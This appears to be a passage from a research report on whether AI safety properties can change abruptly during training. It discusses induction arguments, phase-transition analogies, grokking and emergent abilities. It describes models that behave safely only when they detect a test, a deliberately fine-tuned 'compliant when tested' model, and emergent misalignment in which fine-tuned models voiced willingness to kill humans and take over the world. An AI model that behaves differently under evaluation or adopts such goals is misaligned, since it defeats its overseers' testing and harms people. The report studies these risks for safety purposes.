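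Preferring the simpler hypothesis doesn't settle which prediction to trust. "Safe" is shorter than "safe until step 1,000" in English, but length depends on the language, as Goodman's bleen speaker shows. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any set of starting probabilities can be described as a preference for simplicity in a suitably chosen language. Counting hypotheses doesn't help either. Suppose we observe that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, in arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by 19. The obvious rule is that x gives x, which predicts that 0 gives 0. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, but predicts that 0 gives 9. Statisticians often recommend choosing from a small family of rules, to avoid fitting the data by luck. That doesn't favor either rule here, because the obvious one belongs to a family of 361 straight lines and the other to a family of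 361 curves.

Their own proposal is to prefer predictions that a short computer program could make with access to everything the forecaster already knows. This gives arbitrary rivals very little weight. Singling out one step in a million takes about 20 binary digits, so if each extra digit halves a program's weight, a rival that switches at one arbitrary step gets roughly a millionth of the weight of plain "safe". Their example is a long string of zeros. A predictor that treats the string as one continuing sequence assigns a higher and higher probability to another zero, because no short program would stop at exactly that point.

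The rival prediction is much shorter to describe when something marks the step where behavior changes. Anyone who has the training plan can describe it as "safe until the developer adds a new reward signal", wherever in the run that change comes. Ebtekar and colleagues also consider a predictor that starts afresh on each new episode and uses the old record only as background. That predictor never becomes certain that the new episode will begin with a zero, however many zeros came before. The value of a long safe record therefore depends on whether further training continues the old sequence or begins a new one. A developer that has changed its data and its rewards has arguably begun a new one, though the mathematics doesn't settle this. The ideal predictor is also impossible to compute, so nobody can run it to find q.

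Other philosophers hold that we may project a property from observed cases to new ones when they belong to a natural kind, a group whose members resemble one another for an underlying reason. Emeralds are green because of traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and the next emerald will have them too. Successive checkpoints from one training run form a loose kind, since they share a design and much of their history. But the developer alters the model between checkpoints, often to change how it behaves. A naturalist counting white swans can rely on the swans staying the same species throughout the count. People who study AI models can't rely on anything like that, and their findings about one model may soon be out of date. Belonging to a kind also doesn't rule out an abrupt change, since water remains the same substance when it freezes.

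John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that facts about the particular subject, rather than any universal rule, justify an inductive inference. He calls this the material theory of induction. A chemist who melts a few samples of bismuth may conclude that all bismuth melts at 271°C, because chemical elements generally have uniform melting points. The same reasoning would fail for wax, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

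A developer's local facts would be about training. It might know from repeated measurement that a certain kind of fine-tuning has never changed the refusal rate of similar models by more than a small amount. Or it might know something about the model's internals. Bakman and colleagues proved that models with identical behaviour can respond differently to the same further training. A simple way to make such a pair is to take two neighbouring layers with no other operation between them and multiply the weights of one by a matrix and those of the other by its inverse. The two changes cancel, so every answer stays the same. But a training step alters each layer separately, so it can affect the original and the altered model quite differently. No test of behaviour would reveal this beforehand, but someone who knows what to look for could find the difference in the weights.

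If the local facts include abrupt switches in similar models, Norton's theory doesn't license an unqualified prediction of "safe". It may still license a narrower prediction, like "water is liquid above 0°C", provided the developer knows where the switch comes and how far the model is from it. Someone had to establish these facts by induction, so Hume's problem remains, but the developer isn't trying to solve it. The developer wants to know whether its prediction rests on anything as solid as the chemist's, and Norton's theory at least shows it which facts to check. Entrenchment and simplicity, by contrast, mostly help against rival predictions that nobody had any reason to believe.

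### Two good inferences that do not join

Even if local facts support each step of an argument, the steps may not add up. Reynolds writes this as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Two inferences can each have enough support for the purpose at hand while their combination does not, because the conclusion of the first may differ from the premise of the second. The two may concern different systems, groups of cases, conditions, outcomes or periods, and using the same word for both can hide the difference. Reynolds mentions sellers who advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or cases) because of how they had built the tools. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

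Suppose a developer trains checkpoint A into checkpoint B and wants to know how B will behave in use. One sound study shows that A's test score is a good guide to A's behaviour in use. Another shows that this sort of training does not change test scores, so B scores as well as A. Together, the studies do not establish that B will behave well in use, because neither tested whether B's score is a good guide to B's behaviour. The extra training might have kept the score up but made it a poor guide, for instance if the new reward signal resembled the test questions and B learned to do well on those in particular.

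A developer with 95% confidence in each study can't multiply the two figures to get about 90% confidence in the conclusion. That would be right only if the second figure were the chance that B behaves well in use, given the first result, and it isn't. The two studies may also share a weakness, such as a fault in a set of prompts used in both, which would undermine both results.

To fill the gap, the developer needs evidence about B in use. Reynolds lists four common sources of support for such a step: sampling the target cases directly, deliberately varying the features that might matter, background knowledge, and repeating the study on new systems or at new sites. A monitored trial of B would be the most direct, although it exposes real users to a model whose safety is in doubt. If the trial is good enough, it may replace the old evidence about A. Reynolds's method identifies gaps in an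 argument but doesn't fill them, and a developer would find many of these gaps without it by recording exactly which checkpoint and conditions each result concerned.

### Safe when tested

Evaluation awareness is behaviour that depends on signs that the model is being tested. It makes "safe when tested" a realistic rival description, which is a case of saferous where E is the condition that a test is under way. Every pass fits this description because every pass comes from a test, and a test is not severe if an unsafe model recognises it.

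Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, counts a model as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal that carries information about whether it is being tested, such as the wording of the instructions or the format of the questions. This definition does not require the model to intend anything. A model may behave well in tests as a means to some other end, or merely because it relies on a quirk of the test questions, and the two cases look the same during the test.

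Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the tester sees only a finite set of exchanges, that the possible models include some whose behaviour depends on the signal, and that at least two different models agree on everything in the test but disagree somewhere outside it. Under these assumptions, no test of that kind can tell those two models apart. If both give each answer with the same probability in every tested exchange, then every possible set of results is equally probable under both, and no rule for reading the results can distinguish them better than chance. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro is open about the result being conditional. The theorem does not establish whether such pairs exist in practice.

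In the first of his two illustrations, simulated agents cross a grid that contains lava. Guardrails are always present in the tests but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other avoids it when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, those rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

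In the second, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, to print a refusal label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and a compliance label when told that it was in real use. On new prompts it printed the right label every time. When he reworded those statements without changing their meaning, it printed the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. About two-thirds of the time it printed no valid label, and when it did print one, it was the refusal label 959 times out of 960.

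Santos-Grueiro's experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a small model that is "compliant when tested", but this model responded to particular words, so a tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed something odd. A more capable model might respond to the meaning, in which case rewording would not expose it. Because Santos-Grueiro built the behaviour in on purpose, the experiment is no evidence about how often it arises by itself.

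Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI provided some evidence on that in September 2025, when they reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one reinforcement-learning run. A model that notices a test may still behave the same way outside it. But a tenfold rise during training means that the same score can be weaker evidence at a later checkpoint than at an earlier one. This rise is a measured cause of the gap between A and B.

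Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much the signal can change the model's behavior. Let I be the information that the signal carries about whether the model is in a test or in use, when each is equally likely beforehand. Then the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most √(2I). If a simple cue lets the model guess correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points, which is too loose for a developer who wants a failure rate below 0.1%. For the limit to be 0.1 percentage points, the model would have to guess correctly no more than 50.05% of the time. Making tests more realistic helps, but this guarantee becomes useful only when they are almost perfectly realistic.

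### How much the argument proves

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, claims that no testing can ever establish that a language model is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts on human values. He makes the argument in the journal *AI & Society* and summarises it in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. A language model can face endlessly many situations, and researchers can observe only a tiny share of them. No model has ever had power over humanity, for example, so no test has covered that case. A model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or it might have learned to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lie after that. Both rules fit all the evidence from before that date. He thinks research into the inner workings of models has the same problem.

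That date has passed, but anyone can choose a later one. A more serious objection is that, by the same argument, we couldn't trust bridges or people. Every load test on a bridge fits "stands until next Tuesday", and every kind act by a friend fits "kind until there is money in being unkind". We still cross bridges, and it is reasonable to do so. The argument also counts against Arvan's own remedy, which is to manage AI as societies manage people, with police, armies and social pressure, because all the evidence that deterrence works also fits "works until next year".

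The best reply on Arvan's side is that we know things about bridges and people that we don't know about language models. Engineers understand how steel fails, and a bridge is no stronger when an inspector is watching. People do behave better when watched, but they share a biology and a long record, and few of them ever get the chance to act against everyone at once. If a model had developed goals its developers didn't intend, passing its tests could serve those goals. This reply seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Arvan's. It gives reasons to distrust present tests of present models, which could go away if researchers learned more, while the original proof would apply however much they learned.

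Arvan also moves too quickly from the number of rivals to their probability. Infinitely many rivals can together have little chance of being true. For example, if the chance of a switch on day n is 0.001 × (1/2)^n, the chances for all future days add up to one in a thousand. Arvan shows that the unsafe rivals are consistent with the evidence, but he would need something more to show that they are likely.

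*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) also counts possibilities but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It concerns a proposed AI that only makes predictions and works behind a separate safeguard. To cause serious harm, the system would have to deviate from honest prediction in many coordinated ways. Such systems are a tiny fraction of those that training might produce, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. The argument holds only if chance could not bring about the harm and training does not encourage it. These conditions are reasonable for an elaborate plot but much less so for sycophancy, which needs no coordination and which the thumbs-up reward in OpenAI's April 2025 update probably encouraged. Counting possibilities is therefore a poor guide to q unless one also knows what the training rewards.

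Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives a mathematical version of the pessimistic view in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, which considers systems that rewrite their own programs. He argues that no algorithm can determine, from the fact that a system is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. This follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding what a program will do, as opposed to how it is written. He concludes that an algorithm can give a lasting safety certificate only to a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

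The result rules out an infallible method that covers every possible system, but not a good estimate for a particular one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one could in principle verify a single fixed finite system, though this might take an impossible amount of computing time. A developer's task is also easier than the one in the theorem. Its training run is finite, so it can finish the run and test the resulting model before anyone uses it.

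That option is less useful when a failure would be irreversible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the worry that people will have to succeed on the first safety-critical try, because failure could leave nobody able to try again. Developers can still learn from failures in less dangerous settings beforehand, for example by putting a model in charge of a simulated power grid. How much they learn will depend on whether the model can distinguish the simulated grid from a real one.

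## What counts as an abrupt change

A tester has a fair chance of catching a property that switches slowly, because some tests will take place while it is changing. How suddenly a property switches therefore matters, as does the definition of "suddenly". AI researchers have borrowed several precise terms for this from physics, including "phase transition", which describes changes like freezing and boiling. These terms are useful, but they can lead readers to think that neural networks are as well understood as the physical systems the terms were developed for.

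A control parameter is the quantity someone varies, and an order parameter is the measured quantity that shows which state the system is in. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of boiling. As the temperature rises, the density of water falls suddenly at the boiling point, so temperature is the control parameter and density is the order parameter. In training, the control parameter might be the number of steps and the order parameter the share of harmful requests the model refuses. Choosing an order parameter takes some prior understanding of the system, and a tester who chooses badly can miss the change. OpenAI had no order parameter for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update.

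### A magnet in one equation

The simplest model of a magnet consists of a great many atoms, each pointing up or down. The magnetisation m is their average direction. It is 1 if they all point up, −1 if they all point down and 0 if they are evenly split. Each atom tends to line up with the average of the others and with any magnetic field h applied from outside, while heat flips atoms at random. In a total field b at temperature T, an atom's average direction is tanh(b/T), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The other atoms act like an extra field of strength m, so b is m + h, and

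m = tanh((m + h)/T)

The magnetisation appears on both sides of the equation because it is an average that the atoms both determine and respond to. This feedback makes abrupt changes possible.

With no outside field, m = 0 always solves the equation. When T is above 1, it is the only solution. Below 1 there are two more, equal and opposite, and the magnet settles into one of them. For small x, tanh x is close to x − x³/3, so just below T = 1 the size of m is about √(3(1 − T)). The magnetisation is 0 at T = 1, 0.17 at T = 0.99, 0.53 at T = 0.9 and 0.96 at T = 0.5.

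Physicists call this a continuous transition. The magnetisation never jumps, but its rise is infinitely steep at the start, and the first 1% of cooling produces about a third as much magnetisation as 10% does. Physicists usually use "critical point" to mean a point like this one, but this report uses it for any value of the control parameter at which the state changes.

### Jumps, steep slopes and scoring rules

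A different kind of change happens if the temperature stays at 0.9 and someone slowly reverses the field. While the field points weakly down, the magnet settles at about −0.53. Once the field points up, it settles at about 0.53, and it has no settled state in between. This is a first-order transition, and the order parameter really does jump. (A real magnet may stay in its old state for some time after the field reverses, which becomes important when the route taken by training matters.)

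At a temperature slightly above 1, the same reversal is smooth but can still be very steep. Physicists call this a crossover. The table compares the two.

| Change in the field | Magnetisation at T = 0.9 | Magnetisation at T = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.56 to 0.56 | −0.27 to 0.27 |
| −0.001 to 0.001 | −0.53 to 0.53 | −0.08 to 0.08 |
| −0.0001 to 0.0001 | −0.53 to 0.53 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

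Someone who measured only at −0.01 and 0.01 would see a sudden reversal at both temperatures. If the measurements were closer together, the crossover at one temperature would look gradual, but the jump at the other would stay the same size however small the gap between measurements.

A scoring rule can also produce a jump by itself. Suppose we call a magnet "magnetised" if m is above 0.5, and then cool it with no outside field. The verdict changes from no to yes at about T = 0.91, although m rises smoothly, from 0.47 at T = 0.92 to only 0.53 at T = 0.90. The pass mark in a safety evaluation is a rule of this kind. If the limit is 1%, a model whose rate of harmful answers rises from 0.9% to 1.1% goes from passing to failing, and a list of passes and failures would not show how small the change was.

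Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large magnet has a transition. A finite magnet has finitely many arrangements of atoms, and the probability of each varies smoothly with the temperature and the field, so the average magnetisation does too. At T = 0.9, the long-run average magnetisation of a magnet with N atoms in a field h is roughly 0.53 × tanh(0.53Nh/0.9). With 1,000 atoms, nearly all of the reversal happens over a range of fields about 0.007 wide. With 10²² atoms, about as many as in a gram of iron, the range is about 7 × 10⁻²², which is too narrow to distinguish from a jump with any instrument.

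In the strict sense, only infinite systems have transitions, which rules out neural networks and even a kettle of water. AI researchers use looser definitions. For Arnold and colleagues, a transition is any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour when a control parameter varies. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term for qualitative shifts in general, without assuming that a model's behaviour and its internal workings shift together.

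### Abrupt between two tests

For testing purposes, a change is abrupt if it can complete between two successive evaluations. Let w be the amount of training the change takes and d the amount between evaluations, in the same unit. If w is larger than d, at least one evaluation comes during the change and may detect it. If w is smaller than d, the change is abrupt, and the chance that no evaluation comes during it is 1 − w/d, provided the timing of the change is independent of the testing schedule. For example, a change that takes 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of falling entirely between evaluations 10,000 steps apart.

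The same change can be abrupt for one developer and gradual for another who tests more often. Even a well-timed evaluation may use too few prompts to detect the change, since it takes thousands to notice that a low failure rate has doubled.

Whether a change counts as abrupt also depends on what it is measured against, such as model size or training time. In an online discussion in 2023, Anthropic staff wrote that abrupt changes of safety properties were "very possible", but that they tended to expect a bit of continuity. They noted that even the abrupt changes seen with model size mostly took place over order-of-magnitude changes in computing power, though some changes during training were much quicker. They did not claim to be confident about this. There is at least one possible exception for model size. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and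 colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which increasing a model's number of parameters, or weights, by 30% was enough to produce reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated.

Even a gradual change, spread over a tenfold increase in model size, can start and finish between two evaluations if the developer evaluates only finished models. In March 2023 OpenAI offered four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, so the whole change could have happened between those two. A developer who keeps training one model is increasing the amount of training rather than the size, so evidence about size applies only loosely.

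Researchers who search for transitions automatically also have to choose an interval. Arnold and colleagues compare the text a model produces on either side of each value of a control parameter and look for the values where the text differs most. The number of neighbouring values they include on each side sets the scale on which a change counts as rapid. When they applied the method to training, they found different transition times for different prompts, so a model may switch one behaviour long before another.

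They also found a sharp change with a trivial cause. When the prompt was just a number, the output of Pythia, a family of open models, changed abruptly between the prompts 2020 and 2021. They think this is because the software that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) keeps numbers just below 2021 as one token but splits 2021 and higher numbers into two.

### Induction heads

One of the best-studied abrupt changes in training concerns a language model's ability to learn from the text it is processing. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that contains many attention heads. Each head carries forward information from selected earlier parts of the text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied one kind, which they call an induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model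 more likely to predict whatever came next that time.

They measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, the difference was less than 0.15 nats, a unit of information. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4 nats, meaning the model gave the right token roughly 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as early on. The difference then stayed at about that level for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and there was a small bump in the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

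The change made models worse at some predictions. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursley" once it had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

Models with only one layer, which can't normally form induction heads, never gained much ability to learn in context. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough to form the heads, one-layer models gained the ability and deeper models gained it earlier. Removing the heads from small models with only attention layers eliminated almost all of it. These results are good evidence that induction heads cause the ability in small models. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads and the ability appear at about the same time, and the researchers had only 15 saved checkpoints of each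 model.

In a large model, this period runs from about 1% to 2% of the way through training. A developer who spaced 15 evaluations evenly over the run would do the first at about 7%, after the change had ended. One who tested every 500 million tokens would do about five evaluations during the period and might reasonably call the change gradual.

Later work found slower changes behind the abrupt one. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. The heads' contributions mostly added together, and only the total changed sharply. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) found that two induction heads in one small model formed several thousand training steps apart.

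Conversely, a smooth curve can hide abrupt changes. Barez and colleagues also describe a theory that models learn many separate abilities, each perhaps quite suddenly, but at different times because some are needed more often in the training data than others. The total loss can then fall smoothly even though each part of it drops suddenly. An average safety score could hide an abrupt change in the same way. If a developer averages refusal rates over 100 equally weighted kinds of harmful request, and the model completely stops refusing one kind, the average falls by at most one percentage point.

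### Grokking

Grokking is a delayed jump in performance, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it in small transformers trained to fill in arithmetic tables. One network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 (arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97). It got nearly all of these entries right within 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of being able to fill in the other half until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to get nearly all of those right.

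Grokking is striking for how late the improvement comes rather than how fast. The improvement looks sudden on a graph of this result because the axis is logarithmic, with equal space for each tenfold increase in steps, and the rise takes up the last of six such spaces. On an ordinary axis, it could fill as much as nine-tenths of the run, and a developer who tested every 10,000 steps might see it build over dozens of evaluations.

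The delay is sensitive to settings that might seem unimportant. Power and colleagues found that on another table, when the network saw about 25% to 30% of the entries, using 1% less data lengthened the median time to learn the rule by 40% to 50%. A switching time estimated from one run could therefore be badly wrong for a slightly different run.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer network to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of all possible sums. It memorised those sums early on, then generalised to the rest after about 10,000 passes through the data. The trained network adds numbers much as one adds hours on a clock. It converts each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the rotations and converts the total back into a number. It does this at five frequencies, and removing those frequencies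 reduced its performance to chance.

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. Both measures changed steadily before the accuracy on new sums jumped. They divided training into memorisation, formation of the general method, and a cleanup in which weight decay, a standard pressure towards small weights, removes the memorised answers. The jump in accuracy comes during the cleanup, after the network has learned the general method. A tester who looked only at the network's answers to new sums just before the jump would have concluded that it couldn't add.

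They needed the finished network to know what to measure, so this doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the jump. Grokking also depends on how researchers set up the training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to large language models, whose training differs in amount of data, weight decay and number of passes through the data. Grokking shows that an ability can stay hidden from behavioural tests for a long time, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in commercial models.

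### Whether the suddenness is in the model or the metric

Some researchers argue that many abilities only seem sudden because of how people score the models. The dispute was first about abilities that appear as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On many tasks, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then did much better.

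Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the models may be improving smoothly. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a task gives credit only when all L tokens are right, the model's score is about p^L. As p rises steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring rule, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. The models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when scored on whole answers, but the same answers improved smoothly with model size when scored on how many digits were wrong. With more test questions, the paper found that the small models did better than chance, at a rate too low for the original tests to detect. In a widely used collection of tasks,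 over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give full credit or none. The paper also produced apparent emergence in image networks by counting an image as correctly reproduced only if the error was below a cutoff.

They claimed only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models can't have any. They also acknowledged that the formula assumes errors on successive tokens are independent, which isn't really true.

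Some researchers reply that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues link sharp improvement to a model's training loss falling below a particular level, and conclude that the metric does not fully explain the jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, denies that the claimed abilities "evaporate" at all.

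*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Barez and colleagues conclude that the metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, losses on individual examples and model internals during single training runs. They consider it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

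Measurement choices seem to explain some apparent abrupt changes, but not all of them. The original evidence of sudden abilities in larger models was weaker than it looked, because it came from comparing a few widely spaced model sizes using all-or-nothing scores. The sudden appearance of induction heads is harder to explain this way. Olsson and colleagues used a score that can take any value, the difference between two average losses, and it still changed within a narrow period of training.

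### When harm depends on the whole task

Even a jump that comes entirely from the scoring rule can matter for safety. Suppose a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network, takes 100 steps, and one mistake ruins the attempt. Mistakes are independent, and each round of further training halves the model's chance of making one at each step.

| Round of training | Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
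|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 3 | 98.75% | 88% | 28% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 94% | 53% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 97% | 73% |

From round 1 to round 3, accuracy per step rises by less than four percentage points, but the success rate on the whole attack rises from 0.6% to 28%. If a tester gives the model 100 attempts in round 1, there is a 55% chance that none will succeed. The developer could then record a pass, skip testing in round 2, and not discover the increase until round 3.

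All-or-nothing scoring is the right metric here because a half-finished break-in usually does much less harm than a finished one. A finished break-in harms the network's owner just as much if the model's accuracy per step rose smoothly. The mirage argument is about whether something discontinuous happened inside the model, which is a separate question from what the model can now do, and a safety evaluation is about the latter.

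The argument does help the developer with forecasting. A tester who measured individual steps would have seen real ability in round 0, when the success rate on the whole task was about one in 38,000. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting for much the same reason. The forecast would still be rough, because an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts, and one that always gets stuck on the same difficult step will do worse.

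A model's tendencies can also jump because of the rule that chooses its output. Suppose a model can start its answer to a request with either a refusal or compliance, and training slowly lowers the probability of refusal from 51% to 49%. If the model picks at random according to these probabilities, users will hardly notice. But if the developer has set the product to always use the more likely option, users will see the model go from refusing that request every time to complying every time.

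### How far the comparison with magnets goes

A network in training does have something in common with a magnet. Both have many simple parts that affect one another, a few overall measurements can describe much of what those parts do together, and a small change in a setting sometimes has a large effect. Barez and colleagues add that attention heads start out more or less interchangeable and then take on different roles, somewhat as the atoms in a cooling magnet start without a preferred direction and then acquire one.

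But the magnet equation describes equilibrium, the state a magnet settles into if the temperature and the field stay fixed. A training run usually stops before the network settles, and the number of steps measures elapsed time rather than acting as a setting like temperature. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, cite a warning by Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from equilibrium, which makes "phase transition" a metaphor.

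A physicist can also use the energy of each arrangement of a model magnet to calculate how probable that arrangement is. Training loss is a little like energy in that training tends to reduce it, but no general law gives the probability that a training run will end at a particular set of weights. The loss also need not include the property the developer cares about. For example, a model can get better at predicting text while becoming more or less sycophantic.

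The most useful thing that training lacks is demonstrated universality, which in physics means that some very different materials follow the same law near their critical points. The magnetisation of certain magnets and the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour both vary as the distance from the critical temperature raised to a power of about 0.33, so a physicist can measure the power in one and predict it in the other. Hong and Hong describe work that found similar regularities across different types of network, but that work concerned how training dies down as the weights stop changing. Nobody has shown such regularities for refusal or honesty. Even if someone did, they would reveal the shape of the change near the critical point but not where that point is. Iron, for example, loses its magnetism at about 770°C and nickel at about 355°C. The location matters because q depends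 mainly on how close the model is to its own critical point.

The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), asked when an analogy gives good reason for a prediction. One of her examples compares light with sound. Reflections correspond to echoes, brightness to loudness and colour to pitch. People can use the analogy to predict features they haven't yet checked, but those predictions can be wrong. Physicists expected light to need a medium to travel through because sound needs one, but light doesn't. On Hesse's account, an analogy supports a prediction if the features the two cases share cause the predicted effect in the familiar case, and no known difference between the cases removes an essential part of that cause.

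The jump in a magnet comes from feedback: each atom responds to the average alignment of the atoms and also contributes to it. To predict a similar jump in a model's refusals, a researcher would need evidence of similar feedback in training. For instance, each component that learns to comply might make it easier for the others to learn to comply. Without such evidence, the analogy only gives reason to suspect a jump.

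Research on grokking comes closest to meeting Hesse's condition. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a general one, and used this explanation to predict new effects that they then observed. In one of these, "ungrokking", a network that has learned the general rule loses it when training continues on too little data. Hong and Hong describe a calculation for a two-layer network in which memorising and generalising are competing stable states, as in a first-order transition. Both results depend on knowing the mechanism in a small network with a simple task.

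Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley and one of Nanda's co-authors, argued more broadly in a series of blog posts in 2022 that AI systems would develop qualitatively new behaviour as they grew, as they had several times before. He took his theme from "More is different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. One of Steinhardt's examples was uranium, which does nothing remarkable in a small piece but produces a nuclear chain reaction when enough of it is packed closely together.

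Physicists can calculate how much uranium will sustain a chain reaction because they know how many neutrons each splitting atom releases and how many escape, but no one can do the same calculation for a dangerous tendency in a language model. Anderson's essay was more about predictability than speed. He argued that knowing the laws governing the parts often isn't enough to predict how the whole will behave. If that holds for neural networks, a developer has reason to expect surprises and to test more often, but will have to estimate q from training runs in which someone observed a safety property change.

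## Whether safety properties switch during training

To estimate q, a developer needs runs in which researchers measured a safety property as training went on, and there aren't many. Most are short fine-tuning runs, unlike the long runs that produce a commercial model, and in many of them the researchers deliberately used bad training data. They are still the most direct evidence of how quickly honesty or refusal can change and what kind of training changes them.

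### Emergent misalignment

Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming examples whose answers contained security holes and did not mention them to the user. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements expressing willingness to kill humans and a wish to take over the world. Neither appeared in the training data. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

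How often misalignment appeared depends on which questions are counted. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences, none of which invites a harmful ending. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, finished it with "end the friendship" after fine-tuning on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after fine-tuning on insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o, misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on the unfinished sentences and by 23.1 on a test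 of deception.

An ordinary safety test may miss such a switch. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, on risky financial advice. The model began to give harmful answers to innocent questions, but they found no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. A developer who tracked only the refusal rate could have passed this model after it switched.

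### When in the run the change comes

Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment using LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones. In its smallest version, rank-1, the added weights can change a layer's output along only one direction, so a researcher can watch that direction change during training. Rao and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime. In *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Truong (2026) describes the model as learning the misaligned direction within a narrow window of steps.

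Behaviour may not change at the same moment as the weights. Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied behaviour directly in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*. Their order parameters are plain-language descriptions of some aspect of an answer, such as how aligned or wordy it is, and another language model judges the answers by them. From these judgements, they can calculate how much of the total change in a model's output each aspect accounts for. Alignment accounted for only about 3%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein, and it got worse last, about 97% of the way through training, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. The behaviour also changed later than the peak in gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data pushes on the weights at a given step.

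This makes testing difficult. If the developer ran its evaluation when the training curves showed the most activity, the model would probably still pass. If the developer waited and compared all of the model's outputs from before and after, it would mostly find changes in style and might miss the 3% that mattered.

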